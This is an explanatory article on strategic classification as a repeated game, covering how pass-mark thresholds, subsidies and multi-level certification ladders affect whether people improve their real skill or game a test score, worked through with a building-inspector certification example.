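# Strategic classification as a repeated game: setting thresholds so that agents improve instead of gaming the score

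## Pass marks, hidden skill and two ways to pass

Strategic classification is the study of decisions about people who know how the decision works and adjust to it. A bank that lends above a certain credit score gives applicants a reason to raise their scores, and so does a university that admits above a certain test result. The name and the standard formulation come from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which combines machine learning with game theory. It opens with the example of the number of books in a child's home, which predicts success at school fairly well. If an admissions office relied on that number, parents would soon buy books just to raise it, without reading them. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops measuring what it used to once people aim at it.

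Some students instead respond to an exam by learning the subject, but a decision-maker who sees only the result may be unable to tell which ones did.

### The certificate

Suppose a professional body certifies building safety inspectors in five grades, and every inspector takes a test once a year to renew her certification. A high score moves her up one grade, a low score moves her down one, and a score in between leaves her where she is. Higher grades bring better-paid work. The body is the *principal*, which sets the tests and rewards. The inspector is the *agent*, who wants the rewards but would rather not put much effort into getting them.

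The principal cares about how good the inspector is at finding faults in a building. This true skill is the *attribute*, written x, which she cannot observe. She sees only the test score, the *feature*, written z. A *classifier* is any rule that turns features into a decision. The simple one here compares the score with a pass mark, called the *threshold* and written μ (mu). Five grades need several thresholds, each higher than the last. The thresholds and their rewards together form a *ladder*.

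### Two kinds of effort, one score

An inspector who wants a higher score can study the building codes and go out on site with a more experienced colleague. She can also buy a set of leaked questions and memorise the answers. The first is *improvement*, the second *gaming*. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, the central model of a ladder with repeated tests, write the amounts of the two efforts as a⁺ and a⁻ and define them by what each changes:

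z = x + a⁺ + a⁻

attribute after the effort = x + a⁺

Both efforts raise the score in the same way, but only a⁺ raises the attribute. Take an inspector with an attribute of 50 who faces a threshold of 60. She can score 60 by studying until her attribute reaches 60, or by memorising ten points' worth of leaked answers, which leaves her attribute at 50. The principal cannot tell from the score which she did.

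Each point of improvement costs c⁺ and each point of gaming costs c⁻. Huang and colleagues make the field's usual assumption that gaming costs less. For the certificate, suppose a point of real skill costs the inspector $200 in fees and lost evenings, and a point gained from leaked answers costs $100.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, attribute the difficulty to the evaluator seeing only features that result from effort. If she could observe the effort itself, she would reward the kind she wanted. They also describe a partial solution. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in at its address, but better food raises both numbers at once, so a review site that weighs the two together can make honest effort the better choice. This solution requires at least two features that the agent has to fake separately.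 The inspector's test yields one number, so the principal has no weights to adjust and can only choose where to set the thresholds.

The literature is not consistent about whether "gaming" implies wrongdoing. Hardt and colleagues use the word for methods that break no rule, while Huang and colleagues treat it as a synonym for cheating. The formal definition depends only on an action's effects, not on whether it breaks a rule. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) uses the example of preparation courses for the SAT, the American college admissions test. The courses are legal, but they count as manipulation in the model because they raise the score without making the student readier for college. Hu and colleagues admit that such courses also teach some of the content. Real activities are often mixed in this way, and the model splits them into an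 amount of a⁺ and an amount of a⁻.

Whether an activity belongs under a⁺ can be a hard factual question. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) imagine a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. An applicant who starts contributing has improved if writing such code makes people better engineers, but has gamed the filter if good engineers merely happen to contribute more. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that reliably brings about improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal relationships among the variables. The certificate model avoids this problem by assuming that the principal knows the effects of studying and of using leaked answers, and doesn't know only which one a given inspector chose. That assumption is too strong for many real tests, though perhaps not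 for this one.

### Who moves first

Suppose that holding the next grade is worth $1,500 to the inspector this year and that she needs ten more points to get it. Doing nothing leaves her with zero. Studying costs $2,000 and leaves her $500 down, while the leaked answers cost $1,000 and leave her $500 up. Gaming is therefore her *best response*, the action that gives her the most when the principal's rule is taken as fixed. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) defines an agent's payoff more generally as the value of the decision minus the cost of changing one's features, and notes that the vast majority of papers assume agents maximise it exactly. Real people probably don't, but the assumption gives the principal a definite response to plan for. It is also cautious, since an agent who overlooks a profitable trick does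 the principal no harm.

Taking the rule as fixed requires that there be a rule and that it stay put. In Podimata's account the moves come in this order:

1. Chance gives the agent her starting point.
2. The principal, who cannot see it, announces a rule.
3. The agent looks at the rule and at her own position.
4. She chooses her best response.
5. The principal applies the announced rule to whatever features the agent presents.

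Game theorists call this a *Stackelberg game*, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm moves first and the others follow. Moving first helps the principal only if she has *commitment*, the ability to bind herself to the rule she announced. If the certifying body publishes a threshold of 60, then quietly raises it to 65 before sending out the results because suspiciously many scores fell at 60 and 61, next year's inspectors will not plan around the published figure. The body will then no longer be able to use the threshold to steer them.

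Hardt and colleagues set up the original game this way, with players named Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier that answers +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant sees it and may change his input, at a cost that both players know. His payoff is the answer he gets minus this cost. Moving from −1 to +1 is therefore worth 2 to him, so he changes his input only when he can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that her answer is right for Contestant's *original* input. She looks for the classifier with the highest payoff, given that Contestant will best-respond. Eleven years later, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives this as the common formulation.

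The principal has reasons to publish the threshold, even though a secret one is harder to aim at. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrets leak, that outsiders can often reconstruct a rule from its decisions, and that regulation sometimes requires openness. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. In the case of the certificate, an inspector can also hardly study towards a standard she hasn't been told about.

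### Money next year

Since the certificate comes up for renewal every year, the inspector has to weigh what they give up now against later rewards. Economists do this with a *discount factor*, β (beta), a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit of reward a year from now. For two periods with payoffs u₁ and u₂, the total is u₁ + βu₂. The third year's payoff is multiplied by β², and so on. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Game Theory* start with the two-period case but use a different letter for the discount factor.

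Let β be 0.8 and let the higher grade pay $1,500 a year for three years. To the inspector today that is worth

1,500 + 0.8 × 1,500 + 0.64 × 1,500 = 1,500 + 1,200 + 960 = $3,660,

against a plain total of $4,500. If the payments went on for ever, the sum would still be finite, at 1,500 / (1 − 0.8) = $7,500. A β of 0.8 describes someone who treats money as if she could always earn 25% interest on it, which is fairly impatient. An agent with β near 0 lives for this year's test alone. The more β rises, the more she cares about where this year's effort will leave her when the next test comes, and it is here that the two kinds of effort begin to differ for her as well as for the principal. Some of what she learned will still be there in a year. The leaked answers will be out of date.

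### Correct decisions, unimproved inspectors

The principal has two separate aims for her tests. She wants correct decisions, so that the people in a grade belong in it, and she wants inspectors who are actually better at the job. Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod (2020) show in *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* that the rule that predicts best may not be the rule that improves people most. In their example, a teacher who sets a test may care more that her students learn the material than that the marks rank them accurately.

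Hardt and colleagues' own solution shows how far accuracy can go by itself. They consider costs that depend only on the price of each state, as when moving from a home with 50 books to a home with 100 costs whatever the extra 50 books cost. For such costs Jury can do as well as possible with a threshold, placed higher than she would place it for honest contestants by exactly the amount that gaming can be worth. (For costs in general they prove that even coming close to the best classifier is computationally intractable.)

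Suppose the body applies the method to a single year of the certificate and wants everyone with an attribute above 60 in the second grade and nobody below. The grade is worth $1,500 to an inspector and fake points cost $100 each, so she will buy up to fifteen. A threshold of 60 would let in everyone from 45 upwards, so the body raises it to 75. An inspector with an attribute of 62 then buys thirteen points for $1,300 and passes. One with an attribute of 58 would need seventeen points for $1,700, which is more than the grade is worth to her, so she doesn't try. Everyone above 60 passes and everyone below 60 fails, while an inspector at exactly 60 is indifferent.

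The body has made no mistakes, but no inspector has learned anything about buildings, and those between 60 and 75 have spent up to $1,500 each on leaked answers to prove a competence they already had. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the *social burden* as the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. It proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, an institution always raises this burden when it makes its decisions more accurate than the best rule designed without gaming in mind. The institution's best threshold in the Stackelberg game is at the end of this trade-off where accuracy and burden are both highest.

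Improving contestants was not part of Hardt and colleagues' problem. Jury's target is the original input, so nothing Contestant does can make him more deserving. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) describes this as the classical assumption. Much later work drops it, including that of Huang and colleagues. In their model, the principal can both improve the agent and classify her correctly, provided improvement comes first. They ask for a ladder on which the agent never games, climbs to the top grade, and in the long run keeps her attribute at or above a target. If she never games, a⁻ is zero and her score equals her attribute, so decisions are correct without raising the threshold to offset gaming.

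The obvious ways to get there cost the principal money. She could audit, sending an examiner to watch inspectors at work and observe x. Or she could subsidise study until earning a point by learning cost less than faking one. Subsidies need care, because Hu and colleagues found cases in which lowering a disadvantaged group's costs of raising its features benefited the decision-maker but left both groups of candidates, including the subsidised one, worse off.

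A ladder of tests uses neither audits nor subsidies, and it does not guarantee honesty. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), a companion paper on tests with random outcomes, reports that under some rules gaming is the dominant policy and completely unqualified agents reach very high levels. A single test cannot make improvement the better choice when gaming is easier, so any benefit of a ladder must come from repetition and from where the principal sets the thresholds. Can thresholds alone lead agents to improve when gaming is easier?

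## Why a single test rewards the cheaper way to pass

If the inspector takes the test only once, thresholds alone cannot make her improve, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose her attribute x is below the threshold μ, so that she is g = μ − x points short, and let passing be worth R to her. If she passes, her payoff is

R − c⁺a⁺ − c⁻a⁻.

If she fails, she bears the costs and gets nothing. She therefore never buys some points but fewer than g, and she never buys more than g, because the extra points don't change the result. If she tries at all, a⁺ + a⁻ = g. Putting g − a⁺ in place of a⁻ turns her total cost into

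c⁻g + (c⁺ − c⁻)a⁺.

The first term is fixed. The second grows with every point of improvement as long as c⁻ is below c⁺, so she sets a⁺ to zero and gains all g points by gaming, provided R is at least c⁻g. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems*, prove both steps for tests that combine any number of features: the agent stops exactly at the pass mark, and she uses only the action that moves her furthest towards it per unit of cost.

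The threshold enters this calculation only through g. It affects how many points she needs, but whether she studies or games depends on the two prices.

In units of $200, the certificate's prices are c⁺ = 1 and c⁻ = 0.5. For an inspector who is four points short, studying costs 4 and gaming costs 2.

| Reward for passing | Payoff from studying | Payoff from gaming | Her best response |
|---|---|---|---|
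| 1 | −3 | −1 | Do nothing |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | Game |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | Game |
| 20 | 16 | 18 | Game |

With a reward of 5, studying is worth the effort, and she would study if nobody sold leaked answers. But gaming leaves her 2 better off than studying at every reward, because both earn the same grade. A certifying body that raises the value of the grade to motivate study will get more gaming.

Moving the threshold does no better, because it changes who tries to pass but everyone who tries still games the test. With a reward of 3, gaming is worthwhile for anyone up to six points short. If the body raises the threshold from 60 to 62, an inspector at 55 gives up and one at 61 starts to buy leaked answers.

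Using the same score in a more sophisticated way, such as giving partial credit or leaving middling scores undecided, doesn't help either. Whatever score the inspector aims for, she can replace each point of study with a point of leaked answers, present the same score and save 0.5. The result therefore covers every one-round rule that depends on z alone. It also assumes that there is only one score, that nobody changes the costs of studying or faking, that a faked point is as dependable as a real one, and that faking doesn't change the attribute. For each of these assumptions, some research has avoided the result by dropping it.

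### Two scores that share one honest cause

Kleinberg and Raghavan let the evaluator choose how to weigh several features. Their agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide, instead of a payoff that falls with each unit of effort, but they note that both set-ups lead to the same behaviour. In their classroom example, a teacher grades a test and homework, and a student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of study adds 2 to each.

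An hour of cheating raises the test mark more than an hour of study does, and an hour of copying does the same for the other mark. But study raises both marks at once, and matching an hour of it would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. The teacher can therefore encourage study by basing the grade on both marks. If marks rise in proportion to effort and each counts for half of the grade, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Study remains the best use of the hour as long as the test's weight is between one third and two thirds. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points and the student stops studying.

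Kleinberg and Raghavan's condition for such weights to exist is

(study's effect on the test ÷ cheating's effect on the test) + (study's effect on the homework ÷ copying's effect on the homework) ≥ 1,

with every effect measured per hour. Here the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. If an hour of study added only 1 to each mark, the sum would be 2/3. The student could then replace every hour of study with 40 minutes of dishonest work and have 20 minutes left over to raise her marks further, so no weights would keep her studying.

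The general version uses a quantity called *substitutability*, or κ. It is the smallest amount of effort, spread over any activities, that does at least as well on every feature as one unit of the activity the evaluator wants. κ cannot exceed 1, because one unit of the activity always matches itself. If κ is below 1, the agent puts no effort into that activity under any *monotone* rule, one where better features never lead to a worse outcome. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the features makes the activity a best response. The agent's budget and how effort turns into feature values affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

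So an evaluator gains nothing by searching among more complicated monotone rules, at least in this model. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) describes a later variant in which nonlinear rules can achieve more than linear ones. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) considers pass-or-fail decisions instead of scores, and allows for agents who don't fully understand the rule or how their features affect one another.

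Jin and colleagues' version of κ, which counts cost instead of hours, is 0.5 for the certificate, because a point of skill costs 1 and leaked answers raise the score by the same amount for 0.5. Suppose the body adds a practical exercise on a building site. Cheating on it takes a separate method that also costs 0.5 a point, while a point of real skill raises both results by one. Faking a point on both tests then costs 1, the same as studying, so κ rises to 1 and the second test is just enough to remove the cost advantage of cheating. If the same leaked answers worked for both tests, adding the second would achieve nothing.

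### Knowing what causes what

To choose her weights, the teacher needs to know how an hour of study affects each mark and that it teaches the student something. Miller and colleagues examine what this knowledge requires. They measure a rule by the average change in people's true quality after everyone has responded to it. They say the rule incentivises improvement if this change is positive, and gaming otherwise.

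Their proof that designing such rules requires causal knowledge shows that any procedure able to design them could also identify causes. Such a procedure would take any set of variables, along with how hard each is to change, and either return a rule that brings about improvement or report that none exists. It could be given two variables known to be linked, such as open-source contributions and programming skill, with skill as the target, contributions effortless to change, and everything else prohibitively hard to change. If contributing makes people more skilled, a suitable rule exists and the procedure finds it. If skill merely leads people to contribute, changing contributions can't affect skill, and the procedure reports that no rule exists. The result therefore shows which variable causes the other. Running the procedure once for each linked pair recovers the direction of every causal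 link, assuming that some change to a cause can always improve its effect.

Observational data cannot in general settle these directions, but experiments can. Miller and colleagues note that their results are not "hardness results per se". A body that has run a trial of its training course may have all the causal knowledge it needs. In the certificate model, the principal has this knowledge from the start, and the inspector still chooses gaming. Knowing the causes is therefore necessary for good incentives but not sufficient.

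Miller and colleagues also give an example in which a rule leads people to improve even though it uses only a feature that has no effect on quality. The agent's cost in this example includes a term, C₁₂, for how changing one feature affects the cost of changing the other, and the average gain in quality is −C₁₂. If C₁₂ is negative, changing both features together costs less than changing each separately, and people improve as a by-product. For example, an inspector might study some of the building codes because doing so makes leaked answers easier to memorise. The basic proof excludes this case by treating the total cost as the sum of the two separate costs.

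### Paying the difference

Jin and colleagues instead have the principal announce a discount on improvement together with the test, and the agent responds to both. With one score, the smallest discount that leads the agent to improve is c⁺ − c⁻ per point, or 0.5 in the example. For the inspector who is four points short, the body pays 2 and she pays the other 2, which is what gaming would have cost her. This result assumes that an indifferent agent chooses improvement, but a slightly larger discount would make that assumption unnecessary.

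The money has to be tied to studying, because an inspector who received cash would still buy the leaked answers and keep the rest. Jin and colleagues have in mind subsidies such as cheaper tutoring. They contrast these with the subsidies in Hu and colleagues' model, which pay only for gaming because the model counts every action as gaming. Jin and colleagues find that a decision-maker always does better by not subsidizing gaming.

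Even a well-aimed subsidy may not reach the people who most need to improve. The principal in this model cares about correct decisions and counts the subsidy as a cost. Suppose the chance that someone is qualified rises slowly at low attributes and faster near the threshold, as Jin and colleagues say it often does over the lower range of real credit scores. The benefit of helping a candidate then levels off the further she is from the threshold, while the cost keeps growing in proportion to the distance. The principal prefers to pay for those who are already close. (If groups also face unequal costs, her choice of subsidy widens the gap in how much they improve.)

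Finding the best discount is computationally intractable in general, but Jin and colleagues give a fast method for finding a worthwhile one in the case just described. They also consider a third party, such as a government, which subsidises the agents and charges the decision-maker for the better decisions that result. If the decision-maker could profit from running a subsidy herself, the third party can run one that covers its costs and serves its own social goal at least as well, though someone still has to fund it.

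### When gaming may not work

A leaked answer might be wrong, or the examiners might have replaced the question. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) therefore lets manipulation and improvement differ in how well they work. The agent chooses to manipulate, improve or do nothing. Each of the first two actions has a fixed cost, rather than a cost per point, and raises her score by a random amount. Improvement costs more but is more likely to raise her score by at least any given amount. She weighs the cost of each action against how much it increases her chance of passing.

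Their simulation, built on American credit-score data, uses scores between 0 and 1, and passing is worth 1 to an agent. Manipulation subtracts 0.2 from her payoff and adds between 0.07 and 0.45 to her score. If she is unqualified, improvement subtracts 0.3 from her payoff and adds between 0.45 and 0.85 to her score. Suppose an unqualified agent is 0.1 below the threshold. Improvement is certain to get her over it, for a payoff of 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. Manipulation works about 93% of the time, for an expected payoff of about 0.93 − 0.2 = 0.73, so she manipulates. If the threshold is raised by 0.4, manipulation can no longer get her over it, but improvement still succeeds about 92% of the time, for an expected payoff of about 0.62, so she improves. In the basic model, raising the threshold could never change how she tries to pass.

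Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under mild conditions, agents' responses take one of three forms:

| Cost of improvement | What agents do, from furthest below the threshold to nearest |
|---|---|
| Low (Type 1) | Nothing, then improve, then manipulate |
| Moderate (Type 2) | Nothing, then manipulate, then improve, then manipulate |
| High (Type 3) | Nothing, then manipulate |

Agents above the threshold do nothing. In all three types, agents just below it manipulate, because even a small boost will probably be enough for them to pass. The costs and boosts determine the type, and the threshold only shifts the points at which agents switch from one action to another. So if improvement costs too much, the basic result applies and no threshold will get agents to improve.

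A firm that anticipates these responses sets a higher threshold than one that ignores them. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show that unqualified agents then manipulate less, while qualified agents manipulate more because some who would have passed easily now fall short. When improvement takes little effort, both groups also improve more. Their proof depends on fairly restrictive conditions on how scores are distributed. They relax some of these conditions in a simulation, with 50 runs of 1,000 agents for each setting. Unqualified agents again improved more under the firm that anticipated their responses, and they manipulated less unless fewer than about a quarter of the group were qualified to begin with.

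These results depend on agents being able to manipulate the score only once and by a limited amount. That seems reasonable for some of the credit-score tricks on which Alhanouti and Naghizadeh based their figures, such as paying to be added to a stranger's well-kept account. But an inspector who can buy as many reliable leaked answers as she needs has no such limit, and a higher threshold only makes her buy more.

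### When changing the score changes the person

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (June 2026) drops the assumption that an easy change of features leaves quality unchanged. In its model, a person's chance of being qualified depends on her features through a fixed rule, which still applies after she changes them in response to the classifier. Someone who raises her features to a level at which 70% of people were qualified now has a 70% chance of being qualified.

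As in the basic proof, the agent changes whichever feature gives the most progress per unit of cost and stops at the pass mark. But the decision-maker should treat her differently. With a single feature, the best threshold is stricter than the one that ignores strategic behaviour and more lenient than the one that treats every change as fake. The paper proves that a decision-maker who cannot estimate the law should treat every change as fake, because this never produces more errors than ignoring strategic behaviour.

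In a simulation based on American income data, 4,091 people changed their features in response to an ordinary classifier, and 1,330 of them became qualified. The classifier had an error rate of 40.6%. With a classifier trained to encourage improvement, 2,640 people changed their features, 2,310 of them became qualified, and the error rate was 6.4%. The simulation determined who became qualified using a relationship between features and qualification estimated from the original data, so the results show how well the method works if that relationship still holds after people respond. The relationship fails when answers leak, because an inspector who raised her score from 50 to 60 by buying answers is not as good as the people who scored 60 honestly. The method still requires the causal knowledge that Miller and colleagues describe, because it assumes that changing the features improves qualification.

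Qiu and Shan (2026), in *Testing under Strategic Manipulation*, study a principal who has two criteria and can give her two tests in any order. They start with bank regulation in Europe, where banks report one ratio monthly and another quarterly. Some banks have run down their liquid assets just before the end of the quarter to improve the quarterly figure, then built them up again. In the main model such changes are always cosmetic, and the principal wants to pass as many qualified agents as possible without passing anyone unqualified. If she treats everyone alike, her best procedure is a fixed order with tests stricter than her real criteria. If agents can first send her a message and she can offer them a choice of procedures, she can select all of the qualified agents and nobody else, but no agent's true attributes change.

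Qiu and Shan then consider the case in which every change is real. The principal does best by using her true criteria as the tests and keeping their order random and secret, provided the boundaries of the two criteria meet at an angle of at least 30 degrees. If the agent knew the order, she could meet the first criterion, pass, and then give up some of that improvement in order to meet the second. When she doesn't know which test comes first, she does better to meet both criteria at once. The design stops agents from meeting the criteria one at a time, but it doesn't have to make them prefer improvement to faking, because in this case they cannot fake.

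None of this helps a body that has one score, no money for subsidies, and inspectors who can buy reliable answers for half the price of learning. The remaining option is repetition, which Huang and colleagues' ladder relies on, but more tests are not enough by themselves. Qiu and Shan find that when attributes are fixed, adding a third test to their two is counterproductive because it only makes the procedure harder to pass. Repetition can change an inspector's choice between learning and buying answers only if her skill stays useful for longer than the leaked answers do.

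## The repeated game and its subgame perfect equilibrium

Huang and colleagues build this difference into their model. An inspector starts each year in a *state*, which consists of her level l (her grade) and her attribute x. The year then runs in this order:

1. She chooses how much to improve and how much to game, and pays c⁺a⁺ + c⁻a⁻.
2. Her score is z = x + a⁺ + a⁻, as in a single test.
3. The body compares z with two thresholds. If z reaches the threshold of the next level, she moves up one level. If z falls below the threshold of her own level, she moves down one. Otherwise she stays where she is.
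4. She collects the reward for her new level, l′. This is r(l′ − 1), where r is the *reward rate*.
5. Before the next test, her attribute becomes x_next = γ(x + a⁺) + δ(l′ − 1).

The *retention factor*, γ (gamma), is the share of her attribute that survives the year. The *leg-up*, δ (delta), is the boost that each level above the lowest gives its holder every year. Huang and colleagues have in mind a student who learns more because the teacher calls on her more often after a good exam result. An inspector in a high grade might likewise get harder buildings and better colleagues. The lowest level brings neither reward nor leg-up, and its threshold is 0, so nobody can fall below it. Gaming raises the cost in step 1 and the score in step 2, but it doesn't appear in step 5.

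### Two years by hand

In units of $200, the certificate still has c⁺ = 1 and c⁻ = 0.5, with β = 0.8. A grade is worth an extra $1,500 a year, so r = 7.5. Suppose the inspector forgets a tenth of what she knows each year, so γ = 0.9, and δ = 2. The five grades have thresholds of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, where forgetting and the leg-up cancel out. In grade 4, for example, an inspector with an attribute of 60 forgets 6 points and gains 2 × 3 = 6.

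For example, an inspector in grade 3 with an attribute of 50 needs a score of 60 to reach grade 4. If she studies, she receives 22.5 minus 10 for her effort, or 12.5. She starts the second year with 0.9 × 60 + 6 = 60, just enough to keep the grade, so she makes no effort and receives 22.5 again. Her discounted total is 12.5 + 0.8 × 22.5 = 30.5.

If she buys the ten points instead, she pays 5 and has 17.5 left. Her attribute is still 50 after the test, and she starts the second year with 0.9 × 50 + 6 = 51. To keep grade 4 she buys nine more points for 4.5, which leaves 18. Her total is 17.5 + 0.8 × 18 = 31.9.

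After two years, gaming is still ahead by 1.4. If she bought her way to 60 again in the third year, she would be 8.1 points short and pay another 4.05, about 2.6 in present value. The inspector who studied would then overtake her. So the better choice depends on how far ahead she looks. In their companion paper on random tests, Huang and colleagues call an agent *greedy* if she maximises only the current period's payoff, and *farsighted* if she maximises the discounted total. A greedy agent never improves when gaming costs less, however many tests she takes.

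### What each side wants

The central model has a farsighted agent and no final year. She chooses her efforts to maximise

Σ βᵗ [r(l′ − 1) − c⁺a⁺ − c⁻a⁻],

where the sum runs over all years t = 0, 1, 2, … and each year has its own efforts and its own new level l′.

The principal's problem, which Huang and colleagues call P(M, r), takes a target attribute M and the reward rate r as given. The principal chooses the number of levels L and their thresholds, seeking the smallest L for which an agent who best responds never games, eventually reaches level L and stays there, and in the long run keeps an attribute of at least M after effort.

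The conditions on the attribute and the top level must hold for an agent who starts at the lowest level, whatever her initial attribute. Her attribute may be below M while she is climbing, provided it doesn't keep falling back below M afterwards. P(M, r) doesn't penalize rewards, but the reward at the top level is r(L − 1), so a shorter ladder also has a lower top reward.

The five-grade certificate meets these conditions for M = 80. A newcomer with an attribute of 0 studies 20 points a year for four years and moves up a grade each year. Her yearly payoffs are −12.5, −5, 2.5 and 10, followed by 30 every year after that, because an attribute of 80 in grade 5 maintains itself. Discounted to her first year, these payoffs total about 51.7. She loses money in the first two years, and the model does not account for newcomers who could not afford that loss and would have to behave differently.

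Showing that this is her best response takes some work. Huang and colleagues describe the solution of P(M, r), which is the chosen ladder and the agent's response to it, as a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, a term from the study of threats.

### A threat nobody would carry out

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing her own strategy while the others keep theirs. This requirement is weaker than it looks. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. If the firm enters, the monopolist can share the market or fight by slashing the price.

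| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Monopolist's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 300 |
| It enters and the monopolist shares | 40 | 50 |
| It enters and the monopolist fights | −10 | 0 |

Suppose the monopolist plans to fight any entrant, and the entrant stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the entrant would lose 10 by entering and the monopolist loses nothing by planning a fight that never happens. But if the entrant did come in, the monopolist would get 50 by sharing and 0 by fighting, so it would share. An entrant who works this out will ignore the threat.

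A *subgame* is the part of a game that remains from some decision onwards, and a set of strategies is *subgame perfect* if it is a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every subgame. The plan to fight fails in the subgame that begins once the entrant is in. Only the other Nash equilibrium, in which the firm enters and the monopolist shares, passes. Rasmusen adds that the threat would work if the monopolist could bind himself to fight, and he recommends modelling such a commitment as a separate, earlier move. The principal's announcement of her ladder is a move of this kind. (If she could change the thresholds later, the game would be a different one.)

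Empty threats can also come from the agent. Suppose the inspector declares that she will do nothing on any ladder with fewer than seven grades, hoping to get two more well-paid grades at thresholds of 100 and 120. If the body believed her, it would offer seven grades, since every shorter ladder would fail, and she would climb them. Neither side could gain by changing its strategy alone, so this too is a Nash equilibrium. But it is not subgame perfect, because if the body announced the five-grade ladder anyway, a newcomer with no skill would earn nothing by carrying out her threat and 51.7 by climbing. Subgame perfection requires the agent to respond optimally to every ladder the principal could announce, including those it never announces.

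Rasmusen's definition also requires every player to know which point the game has reached when a subgame begins. The principal doesn't know this, because she never sees x. This doesn't matter here, since she has no decisions left after the announcement, and the agent knows both her level and her attribute.

### Working backwards when there is no last year

The entrant's reasoning is an example of *backward induction*. As Osborne (2004) defines it in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, a player who has to move works out what everyone will rationally do after each of her possible actions, then picks the action that leads to the result she likes best. For the certificate, this means solving the inspector's problem for each possible ladder, then solving the body's problem.

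Osborne points out two situations in which the method breaks down, and both arise with the certificate. If a game can go on forever, it has no end from which to start. If a later player is indifferent between actions, the earlier player can't tell which one they will choose.

Once the ladder is fixed, the inspector faces a *Markov decision process*, a problem in which one decision-maker acts repeatedly and her payoff and next state depend only on her current state and action. It doesn't matter how an inspector reached grade 3 with an attribute of 50, so she can plan with a rule that gives an action for each state.

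Let V(l, x) be the most she can earn, in discounted terms, from state (l, x) onwards. The *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, links the value of each state to the values of the states she can reach from it:

V(l, x) = max { r(l′ − 1) − c⁺a⁺ − c⁻a⁻ + β V(l′, γ(x + a⁺) + δ(l′ − 1)) }.

The maximum is over non-negative a⁺ and a⁻, and l′ is the level she gets with a score of x + a⁺ + a⁻. The first three terms are this year's reward and the cost of each kind of effort. The last term is the value, discounted by one year, of starting next year at her new level with the attribute she has by then. Huang and colleagues write the same equation with the signs reversed, as a cost to minimise. If she knows V, the equation reduces a plan for infinitely many years to a choice for one year.

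The certificate's V is easiest to find at the top of the ladder. An inspector in grade 5 with an attribute of 80 collects 30 a year with no effort. No plan can earn more than 30 in any year, so the value of this state is 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150. An inspector in grade 4 with an attribute of 60 can reach that state by studying 20 points, for a total payoff of 30 − 20 + 0.8 × 150 = 130. Continuing down the ladder gives the following values.

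| Grade and attribute | This year's payoff from studying 20 points | Value of the state |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5, attribute 80 | 30 (no study needed) | 150 |
| Grade 4, attribute 60 | 10 | 130 |
| Grade 3, attribute 40 | 2.5 | 106.5 |
| Grade 2, attribute 20 | −5 | 80.2 |
| Grade 1, attribute 0 | −12.5 | 51.7 |

To confirm that studying is the best choice, one has to compare it with the alternatives in each state. The inspector in grade 3 with an attribute of 50 has these, among others:

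| Her choice | This year's payoff | Next state | Value of next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 10 points | 12.5 | Grade 4, attribute 60 | 130 | 116.5 |
| Buy 10 points | 17.5 | Grade 4, attribute 51 | 121 | 114.3 |
| Do nothing | 15 | Grade 3, attribute 49 | 115.5 | 107.4 |

Gaming was better for her over two years, but here studying is better by 2.2. Mixing the two does no better than studying alone. Each point she gains by studying instead of gaming costs her 0.5 more now and leaves her with 0.9 of a point more next year. That saves her 0.9 of a point of study, worth 0.72 today, so she gains 0.22 on every point she switches. She doesn't study beyond 60 this year, because a point she doesn't need for the test costs 1 and saves her only 0.72.

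In the second line of the table, she games once and then returns to honest study. From grade 4 with an attribute of 51, her best plan is to study 29 points and go straight for grade 5, which is worth 30 − 29 + 0.8 × 150 = 121. A strategy must include such instructions even for states it never leads to. Osborne suggests reading them as what the player would do if she made a mistake.

This calculation started from a state that leads back to itself. Most ladders have no such state, so the usual method is *value iteration*. It starts by setting V to zero everywhere on the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which gives the value of each state to an inspector with one year left. Putting those values back into the right-hand side gives the values with two years left, and so on. Each round is equivalent to backward induction from an end date one year later, and the end date gradually stops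 mattering. Each round also multiplies the largest error by at most β. In the certificate, every state is worth between 0 and 150, so after 30 rounds every value is within 150 × 0.8³⁰, or about 0.2, of its true value.

The two-year calculation is the second round of this process and shows the effect of a known end date. In her last year, an inspector who makes any effort will game, for the same reasons as in a single test. An inspector in grade 3 also games with two years to go. The result that an inspector never games depends on her having no last year that she can foresee.

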